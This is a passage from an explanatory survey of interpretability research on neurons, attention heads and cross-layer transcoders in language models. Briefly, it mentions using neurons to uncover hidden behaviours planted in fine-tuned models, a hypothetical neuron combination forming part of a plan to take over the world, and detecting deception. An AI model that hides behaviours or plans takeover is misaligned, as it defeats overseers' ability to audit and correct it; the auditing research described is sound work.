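His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were interpretable. When he kept the model size and training data the same but used later improvements in architecture, he found 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron, but the smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. The experiment leaves open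 whether language models, which have to represent far more concepts, behave the same way.

For the mixtures that remain, Cammarata proposes an explanation called recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one pattern and then adds related ones as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the trained neuron may mistake these patterns for an arbitrary mixture. The distinction matters because a short label can describe a concept and its related patterns, but not a random collection.

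### The audit of Qwen3-32B

The essay's main figures for language models count neuron poles rather than neurons. In most recent models, a neuron's activation is a product of two factors:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x}) \times (\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the block's input, $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ are learned vectors, and SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate. The second can be positive or negative, so the activation $h$ can be too. The neuron adds $h\mathbf{w}$ to the residual stream, where $\mathbf{w}$ is a third learned vector. Positive and negative activations push the residual stream in opposite directions and can serve different functions.

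In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor extensions to related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and he and his colleagues cannot yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. He claims similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

These percentages depend on whether an auditor counts closely related idioms in two languages as one thing, and on how weak an activation can be before it no longer counts. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Tools also make mistakes. One listed "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron because it looked only at the preceding text and missed that the neuron often activates when "boat" is about to come next. In sets that Cammarata checked more closely, counting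 only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but he describes these samples as relatively small.

### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

The essay contrasts its estimate with two results from 2023. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. In the OpenAI project, which Cammarata started, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that these explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

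OpenAI's 2023 test and Cammarata's 2026 audit used different models. OpenAI asked whether a short text could predict a neuron's activations, while Cammarata asked whether the things that activate a pole belong together. A neuron can pass the second test and fail the first. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on one token in 1,000 and small, unexplained activations elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A label that predicts every strong activation exactly would explain only about 22% of the variance. If the weak activations were a third as large, the same label would explain about 71%.

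According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model OpenAI studied, have just one main meaning. The use of newer models therefore accounts for less of the gap between OpenAI's result and more recent ones, although Cammarata's criterion still differs from OpenAI's.

### Circuits made of neurons

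The idea that neurons might be good enough predates the essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. In one task, the model had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The parents". They ranked neurons by their influence on the choice, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference almost completely, and a similar number of SAE features was needed to do the same.

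Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse for two reasons. Many used the output of the feed-forward block, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together, and circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger. Most also estimated influence with a noisier method, which Arora and colleagues replaced with one that needs a single backward pass through the model instead of ten.

They also repeated a case study that Lindsey and colleagues did with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the neurons' strength altered the model's top answer. Weakening the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. These results support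 the view that neurons carry separate steps of the reasoning, but the researchers chose the groups by hand and left out over 90% of the circuit. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to read easily.

### What would change for large models

If neurons are good units of analysis, researchers don't need to train a dictionary. For the hypothetical 60-layer model discussed earlier, that would save the four to six million GPU-hours needed to train a CLT. There would be no reconstruction error, since the model computes with these neurons, and researchers could compare the same units at different stages of training. Cammarata also expects size to help, because bigger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, and because each explanation constrains its neighbours, as in a crossword.

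Labelling the neurons would still be a large job. Each neuron in the formula above has three vectors, or 21,504 weights at Kimi K2's width of 7,168. A model with 1.04 trillion parameters can therefore have at most about 48 million neurons, or 97 million poles. At $0.002 per description, the price used earlier, labelling every pole would cost about $190,000, though descriptions based on experiments would cost far more. Mapping the connections between neurons is harder, because 48 million neurons form more than a quadrillion possible pairs.

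Labeling individual neurons may also miss the rarest concepts. A dictionary can in principle grow until it has an entry for each of them, but a model has a fixed number of neurons. Many rare concepts would have to be represented by combinations of neurons, which a list of labels for single neurons would not include.

### Do the labels predict anything?

Someone who searches long enough can find a common theme in almost any set of examples. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes in his newsletter Hyperdimensional a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles. These seem unrelated until one notices that Italy produces them all. That theme could be what the neuron detects, or it could be a coincidence. Checking whether the theme predicts the neuron's responses to new text can tell the two apart.

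The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026), makes such predictions for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Cammarata is one of its co-authors. Language-model agents wrote a description of each neuron tested. Given only that description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Using the descriptions, a model could also write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

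Random text makes the detection test fairly easy. If a neuron activates in one passage in 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5% of both activating and non-activating passages, only about 2% of the passages it flags will activate the neuron. An auditor searching ordinary text for a rare concept would therefore get mostly false alarms.

In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse. They then had a model simulate the neuron's activations token by token from its description. In passages where the neuron was strongly active, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The result applies to one neuron at a time, so it does not show how the model would behave with a whole layer of simulated neurons, which would be the closest equivalent to replacing feed-forward blocks with transcoders.

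They argue that weak activations can be ignored because the model hardly uses them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run raised the loss by only 2.9%. But a small rise in loss can be equivalent to losing a lot of training. In the earlier invented example for GPT-4, raising the loss from 2.0 to 2.18 was equivalent to losing nine tenths of the pretraining compute. On the same scale, a 2.9% rise would be equivalent to losing about half.

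Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They find that most neurons have one group of related functions, or one group that matters far more than the rest, and that the others have only a few groups. This is weaker than the claim that nearly every neuron has one job, but it would be enough for practical work if an auditor could tell from context which function is in use.

### Evidence from outside Goodfire

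Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested related claims in other models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" on two prompts with little else in common, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An existing automated description of the neuron, based on its inputs, does not mention John.

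In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually took many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. These results support Cammarata's general picture, although Shone and Dunlap did not repeat his audit.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on safety tasks. Without any training or labels, the neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

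Other evidence favours learned features. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues compared 50 random neurons with 50 random SAE features and found the neurons much harder to interpret, because they typically activated in several unrelated contexts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are really neurons, but it also cites evaluations in which learned features scored as more interpretable than neurons, and transcoder features scored highest. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image model, explanations based on neurons did worse than ones based on principal components, the directions in which activations vary most.

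Most of these comparisons judge a neuron by the texts or images that activate it. The "John" neuron looks polysemantic under that test, so part of the disagreement may come from the choice of test. The AlexNet result differs because it also concerns how much of the network's function the explanations cover.

### How researchers reacted

Some of the most enthusiastic reactions came from people at OpenAI who do not work on interpretability. OpenAI has talked with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. A survey of reactions on the blog thezvi quotes Ball, who thought the publication day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. It also quotes an observer who noticed that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were calling the work "fine".

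Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. The Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that explanations of neurons will be incomplete. The newspaper gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it activates together with a neuron for socks.

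The example is absurd, but the problem is real, because even a correct label for every neuron would not reveal what a particular combination of neurons does. Cammarata answers that understanding the whole network may be easier than picking out a fuzzy concept like deception, which probably consists of smaller parts that nobody will know about without looking. His most optimistic conclusion, which he labels highly speculative, is that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what researchers need.

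### What neurons leave out

Clean neurons would not remove superposition from the rest of the model. Kimi K2 has up to 48 million neurons writing to a residual stream only 7,168 numbers wide, so their output vectors must overlap. A researcher can calculate one neuron's direct effect on another from the weights, but a vector read from the residual stream still mixes contributions from many neurons and from attention.

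According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, doesn't expect neurons or any other single tool to be enough either. He considers feed-forward blocks already fairly tractable but expects researchers to need other methods for the residual stream and attention. Arora and colleagues held attention patterns fixed when they traced their circuits, so the circuits, like attribution graphs, don't explain how those patterns form.

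## How can the computation done by attention be explained?

For any text, researchers can easily plot an attention pattern, which shows how heavily each position attends to each earlier token. Barez and colleagues recount the debate that began when people first plotted these patterns for language models, about whether the plots explain a model's output. A plot shows which tokens the model attended to, but not what information it took from them or why it attended to them. Current methods are fairly good at identifying the information but bad at explaining why the model attended to those tokens rather than others.

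### Where a head reads and what it copies

An attention block has several heads, which work in parallel, each with its own matrices. For the token at position $i$, a head multiplies the residual stream $\mathbf{x}_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. It multiplies the residual stream at each position $j$ up to $i$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of the two is the attention score:

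$$s_{ij} = (W_Q\mathbf{x}_i)\cdot(W_K\mathbf{x}_j)$$

Most models also divide it by a constant. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, which form the attention pattern:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'\le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}$$

The head's output is a weighted sum of what it reads at each position:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \mathbf{x}_j$$

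The query-key (QK) circuit, formed by $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determines where the head reads, and the output-value (OV) circuit, formed by $W_V$ and $W_O$, determines what it copies. The OV circuit is much easier to analyse because the head's output is linear in the residual stream when the attention weights $A_{ij}$ are held fixed. Doubling a feature at position $j$ doubles its contribution to the output.

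### What frozen attention patterns leave out

Attribution graphs depend on attention being linear once its pattern is fixed. The pattern is not a linear function of the inputs, because queries and keys multiply each other and the softmax normalizes across positions, so Ameisen and colleagues held it fixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* did the same in 2026. This shortcut takes little compute. A similar method described in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) needs only one forward and one backward pass to find a circuit.

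In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended and offered three options: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered "B". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the "B" features on the option's letter to the output "B", which shows that the model copied the letter. But the graph does not show why the model copied "B" and not "A" or "C", which is the hard part of answering the question.

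Edges between positions hide something else too. Each one adds up the effects of every head, and every chain of heads, that could have carried the information. Kamath and colleagues say that for many prompts these omissions make the graphs useless. (The router in a mixture-of-experts model makes a similar choice, which a graph can also hold fixed without explaining it.)

### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

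Their remedy starts from the formula for the score. Before the softmax, the score is a product of two residual stream vectors, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can rewrite each of them as a sum of features. If feature $m$ has direction $\mathbf{v}_m$ and strength $f_m(\mathbf{x}_i)$ at position $i$, multiplying out the two sums gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n f_m(\mathbf{x}_i)\, f_n(\mathbf{x}_j)\,(W_Q\mathbf{v}_m)\cdot(W_K\mathbf{v}_n) + \text{remaining terms}$$

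Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one feature at the query position paired with one at the key position. Researchers can sort these terms by size and read the labels of the features in the largest ones. The remaining terms involve the SAE's constant vector and reconstruction error.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last token of the multiple-choice prompt has an "about to answer" feature at strength 2. Option B has a "correct answer" feature at strength 3, and options A and C each have an "incorrect answer" feature at strength 3. If the matrices give "about to answer" a value of 0.5 when paired with "correct answer" and −0.4 when paired with "incorrect answer", option B gets a score of 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3, and A and C each get 2 × 3 × −0.4 = −2.4. After the softmax, B receives 99% of the attention among the three, and the feature pairs explain why B gets most of the attention.

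A researcher also has to know which heads matter for the answer. Features in distant layers can influence each other through many combinations of heads. In a model with 16 heads per layer, a path across ten layers can pass through one head or none in each, which allows 17¹⁰, or about two trillion, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers, so that each attention step goes through a single head. They could then calculate how much each head contributed to an edge, which they call its head loading.

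However, this makes edges that pass through feed-forward blocks nonlinear, unlike with transcoders, so those edges may describe the model's behaviour only very close to the prompt in question. Kamath and colleagues also tried keeping transcoders and adding dictionaries for attention, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

### What the case studies found

For the multiple-choice prompt, fairly few heads carried the edges to the answer. Their attention scores came mainly from "correct answer" features at the key positions. Some of the score came from the constant term on the query side, which suggests that these heads always attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice. Weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option changed the answer.

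Another prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and Haiku continues with "Sally". The relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" feature from the keys of these heads, the model stopped copying and predicted generic aunt names. This required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. The researchers suspect that when one head stops attending, a later one compensates. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads.

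Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. The heads copy similar information in both cases, so a graph with frozen attention patterns can't explain why the answers differ. Replacing the "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side flipped the answer to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to retrieve the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

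These interventions are good evidence that the feature pairs matter, since they changed both the attention and the answer. But they cover only a few prompts that the researchers picked, most of them very short.

### What pairs of features do not explain

The method explains attention scores, but the model uses the attention pattern, which depends on how the scores compare. Suppose that another token in the invented example has a score of 5. Option B's score is still 3, with the same breakdown into feature pairs, but its share of the attention falls from 99% to 12%. A full explanation therefore has to include why the model did not attend elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores at every position, including negative contributions, but have to look for the important ones by hand.

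The method also does not fully account for position. Many models use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, so part of the attention score depends on information that is not in the residual stream. The researchers left open how the model would find the most recent of several aunts in the "Aunt Sally" case. Reconstruction error is another limitation. They could not find out in detail how Haiku computed its "correct answer" features, because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

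The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of active features, a problem that *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) also raises for GPT-2 small. With a hundred active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs of positions, which makes five billion terms per head. Researchers can use head loadings to choose which few to calculate, but an attention score can still be the sum of many small terms, too many for a short list to capture.

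In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for a shorter description of attention by splitting the space where queries and keys interact into a few low-dimensional parts that people can interpret. A head's score is high when the query and key align in one of these parts. In large language models, they found parts for semantic categories and for binding, which is keeping track of which items in a text belong together.

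### Dictionaries and replacement modules

Another approach is to replace attention with units that are easier to interpret, as transcoders do for feed-forward blocks. The simplest version is an SAE trained on the attention block's output, which shows what the block wrote at each position but not why the heads attended where they did. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic added such SAEs to attribution graphs and found them less useful than expected, because people could often guess the new features from the original graph.

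Multi-token transcoders worked better. Each feature reads one position and writes to others, using its own fixed mixture of the heads' attention patterns. In a transcoder with 100,000 features for an 18-layer model, many features had clear meanings. One attends to whatever breaks a pattern, such as a 2 in a long list of 1s. But this method also uses the original model's attention patterns, so it doesn't explain where they come from.

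Jermyn and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the attention patterns themselves from matched pairs of query and key features, with one query direction and one key direction in each pair. They could not match the patterns well with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand features, all for induction (finding an earlier occurrence of the current text and copying what came next), accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more did not reduce the error. They suspect that single directions are too simple to describe how patterns form, though a flaw in their training setup could also explain the result. They present all of this as preliminary.

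Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), described in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), goes further by learning its own attention patterns. It has many more heads than the original attention block, but only a few are active on each token. Each Lorsa head writes along a single direction, like a dictionary feature, and groups of heads share a QK circuit about as complex as an original head's. Lorsa therefore makes the attention output easier to interpret, but explaining where the heads attend remains almost as hard as before.

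OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, combined Lorsa with transcoders into what it calls complete replacement models, which replace both attention and feed-forward blocks. According to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), Neuronpedia users can build graphs based on this kind of model for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs show attention as separate nodes, each listing the feature pairs that contributed most to its score.

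### Training models to attend less

Researchers can also change the model to make its attention easier to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave each head a switch for every pair of tokens, which blocks the connection when it is off. They then trained existing models to use as few connections as possible while keeping their prediction loss close to the original. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, or fewer than ten per head in the 64-token texts they used, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. The open model OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

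Explanations became much smaller. In a task that required copying a letter from an earlier sequence, it took 61 heads to account for 90% of the preference for the right answer in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version. Explaining 90% of an edge in an attribution graph took on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. Calculating which heads carried a graph's edges took minutes instead of hours, because blocked connections contribute exactly zero.

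The explanation applies only to the retrained model. The large drop in connections is a reason to suspect that the original often reaches its answers differently. Any such difference matters less if the developer is willing to deploy the sparse model. Draye, Lei and colleagues found that OLMo largely kept its benchmark performance after the retraining, but they did not build feature graphs for it because training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would have taken too much compute.

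### Why heads are hard to label

Most of this work still relies on heads as units, although a head can do several unrelated things. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool that shows a head's behaviour across a wide range of texts, not just on the task where researchers first noticed it. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was known to help measure line length. The tool showed that it also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens of years such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". The three uses formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. This description was still incomplete, because the head attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, which nobody could have predicted from the feature pairs.

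The head that selects multiple-choice answers was most active on examples that were not multiple-choice questions. It also responded when the model was about to name a sentiment or a speaker, and in each case it copied content relevant to what came next. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general function, but they can't describe it precisely enough to test.

A third head attends to the odd one out. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country when one did not, the head attended from the country most strongly to the foreign city. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. One reason is that an earlier head may have written information to an unremarkable word. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a", partly because an earlier head had written Zambia-related features there. Changing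 "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia" reduced that attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

Jermyn and colleagues found indirect evidence for the reverse problem, attention superposition, in which several heads share one job. When they restricted each multi-token transcoder feature to a single head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features attended more often between seemingly unrelated tokens. They concluded that superposition across heads and layers was likely. Luger and colleagues still suspect it exists but say nobody has confirmed an example in a real language model. The transcoder result shows that combinations of heads are a better basis for a dictionary than single heads, but it doesn't identify a specific job that no single head performs alone.

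Unlike a polysemantic neuron, a polysemantic head does not by itself imply superposition, because it can write the output of each of its jobs along a different direction. A neuron writes along only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. Luger and colleagues would like someone to split the line-length head into three simpler heads and show that together they reproduce its output. Existing replacement modules could in principle separate such jobs, but they tend to break up a single job such as copying into many features, because each feature can write along only one direction.

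### How much of attention researchers can explain

The evidence for production models consists of case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku. These cover a handful of prompts and a few heads, with no estimate of what share of the model's attention they represent. Results for whole models exist only at smaller sizes. The complete replacement models on Neuronpedia are for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Sparse attention has been scaled to a model with 7 billion, but without feature graphs.

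Tools for browsing attention heads have spread faster than explanations of what the heads do. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reported that, by June 2026, Neuronpedia had HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, or roughly a thousand per model. A researcher studying one head a day would need about four working years to get through a thousand heads, and the heads that Luger and colleagues examined suggest that a day would often not be enough. Researchers have studied heads that attend over long distances less than others, although these heads may matter most for long inputs.

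## How can a computation be followed through many layers?

Even with attention patterns held fixed, researchers have to follow information up through the layers. Models often rebuild or strengthen the same feature many times, and each extra layer multiplies the number of routes from the prompt to the output.

In many models, the residual stream vector grows roughly exponentially in length from layer to layer. Each block rescales the stream to a standard length before reading it, so information from an early layer makes up a shrinking share of what later blocks read. Suppose a layer writes "Texas" at strength 10 into a stream of length 20, and the length then grows by 5% per layer. After 30 layers the stream is about 86 long, and "Texas" needs a strength of 43 to keep its share. Heimersheim and Turner, who observed this growth in three families of open models, conjectured that it makes room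 for new information by shrinking the old information's share. Later layers then have to amplify any old information the model still uses. Ameisen and colleagues saw the same growth in their 18-layer research model.

The number of routes grows even faster. At a single position, information can pass through each feed-forward block or go around it, which allows $2^L$ routes in a model with $L$ layers. That is 262,144 for 18 layers and more than two quintillion for the 61 layers of Kimi K2, before counting attention or the choice of features within each block. The matrix sum behind the replacement score adds up the influence of all these routes at once, so the total is easy to compute, but it is hard to find the few routes that explain an answer.

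### Three ways to draw the same chain

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Intuitively, this takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Suppose the model computes "Texas" in layer 8, strengthens that representation in every layer up to 15, and uses it in layer 16 to promote "Austin". (These layer numbers are invented.) Three kinds of dictionary would represent this computation differently.

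| Dictionary | Nodes for "Texas" | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| One transcoder per layer | 8 | Dallas → Texas (layer 8) → … → Texas (layer 15) → say Austin |
| Crosscoder over layers 8 to 15 | 1 | Dallas → Texas (somewhere in layers 8 to 15) → say Austin |
| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | 1 | Dallas → Texas (layer 8) → say Austin |

The per-layer chain has nine steps and the CLT's has two. If features account for 90% of the influence at each step, 39% of the influence along the per-layer chain passes through features at every step, compared with 81% for the CLT's. The per-layer chain can also break if the dictionary for just one layer lacks a Texas feature, and a researcher then cannot trace it further back.

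A crosscoder avoids the repetition because its layers share one set of features, but it does not show which layer computed a feature first. If both steps fell within its span, "Texas" and "say Austin" would be active together, with nothing to show which came first. A CLT shows the order because each of its features reads from a single layer.

Real graphs show a similar contrast. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path length of 3.7 with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT merged these features into features in layer 1.

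### Testing the Dallas chain

Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to build the graph for Haiku and grouped related features by hand. "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and "capital" features promote features for saying the name of a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together promote "say Austin" features. The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the Texas step.

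The researchers then tested the graph on Haiku itself by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

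The most direct test replaced the middle step, Texas, with California. The researchers found California features on a matching prompt about Oakland, then activated them on the Dallas prompt while inhibiting the Texas features. Haiku answered "Sacramento". Some other swaps needed stronger changes, particularly when the new place was not a US state.

Only some of these results are independent evidence for the graph. In each test, the researchers fixed the feed-forward outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer and let the model run normally from there, so direct effects on features up to that layer agree with the graph automatically. Only the later, indirect effects and the model's answer could have contradicted it, so the change to "Sacramento" is stronger evidence than the drop in "Texas". Arora and colleagues' neuron experiments on Llama 3.1 8B also support a separate Texas step, without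 relying on a learned dictionary.

The tests do not show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut, because setting Texas features to a negative value pushes the model away from "Austin" even if they contributed little to the original answer.

Whether a model answers correctly can also depend on the layer at which each step happens. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes fail two-step questions because they finish the first step too late, in layers that lack the mechanisms for the second. Diagnosing such a failure requires an explanation that places each step in the right layer.

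### When the dictionary takes a shortcut

CLT features can write directly to many later layers, which makes the graphs shorter but can also make them wrong. For example, an early "Dallas" feature could write "Texas" into the output of layer 8 and "Austin" directly into the output of layer 16. The CLT would reconstruct both layers well, but its graph would show "Dallas" causing "Austin" with no contribution from "Texas". The graph would predict the right answer on the original prompt, but it would also predict that swapping Texas for California changes nothing, which is false for Haiku.

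Training can favour such shortcuts. The usual sparsity penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's output vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a joint length of √9 = 3, while nine separate features that each write to one layer have a total length of 9. Designs that fix the number of active features do not penalise extra outputs. The training objective also does not reward reproducing the model's intermediate steps.

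Researchers have shown the effect in a network small enough to check by hand. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and answers "yes" if the first two differ and the last two also differ. Its first block detects the differences, and a single neuron in its second block combines them. A CLT trained on this network reproduced the output of both blocks perfectly without using any features in the second. The CLT's first-layer features acted as a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four input combinations that lead to "yes", and wrote the second block's output directly. Per-layer transcoders recovered the network's two actual steps.

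A lookup table is easy to build when there are only 16 possible inputs, but harder to build for a rule that covers many cases. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a feature that reads two numbers directly and is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no such feature can detect exactly the pairs that add up to 5. A shortcut would need separate features for narrower combinations. This suggests that shortcuts are most likely for common facts and memorised text, where a few combinations cover most of the training data.

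The evidence from language models is less direct because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, graphs from a CLT attributed nearly all direct influence on the output to the first two layers, but graphs from per-layer transcoders spread it roughly evenly across all layers.

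The two methods also produced different explanations of how Gemma continues the MIT software licence with "sell". The CLT graph looked like pure memorisation. The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also responded to such lists in unrelated texts. Changing the strength of these features made the model write "selling" instead. The CLT seems to have missed a general step that the model uses, although per-layer transcoders can also show structure that the model doesn't have.

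Zhuo and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern in a deeper model, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. When their CLT could distribute its active features freely across layers, it used 13.8 per token in layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, and only 0.9 in layer 36. They attribute this to the CLT being able to write from early layers to later ones with little penalty. But the middle layers received the largest share of features, so the CLT had not collapsed the whole computation into the first few layers.

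Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their Copenhagen example. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two then strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT graph does not show this exchange, so it misdescribes the model if the exchange occurs in the model.

### Checking for shortcuts and preventing them

One warning sign is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with far more active features in early layers than per-layer transcoders have for the same model. Another is a layer where the CLT has no active features, but switching off the original model's neurons in that layer changes the answer. Neither sign proves that a particular chain is wrong.

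A more specific test blocks information from passing between two layers of the original model. Suppose a researcher removes "Texas" from what layer 9 reads but leaves it in place for every other layer. The "Texas" feature should change little if layer 9 merely strengthens it, but if layer 9 turns "Texas" into "Austin", it should no longer be able to do so. To use this test on a large model, researchers need to know which directions carry the information, and other layers may compensate for the removal.

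Inputs unlike the training data offer another check, since a lookup table and a real two-step computation are more likely to disagree there. Agreement would still not prove that the mechanisms match, because different procedures can give the same answer on every input. (Multiplication by repeated addition and by the method taught in school is an example.)

One proposed change to training is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to, but in an informal trial on Qwen 3 models this made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. Another is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In the hypothetical 60-layer model discussed earlier, limiting each feature to its own layer and the next four would also reduce the number of decoder blocks from 1,830 to 290, but it would not remove shortcuts within those five layers.

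### How errors grow with depth

When a dictionary replaces every feed-forward block at once, the errors it passes up can produce activations unlike any it saw in training.

How fast the errors grow depends partly on their directions. Suppose each replaced block adds an error equal to 5% of the length of the residual stream. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they add up to about 21% after 18 layers and 39% after 60. If they all point the same way, the totals are 90% and 300%. This calculation leaves out the effect of later blocks, which can make earlier errors larger or smaller.

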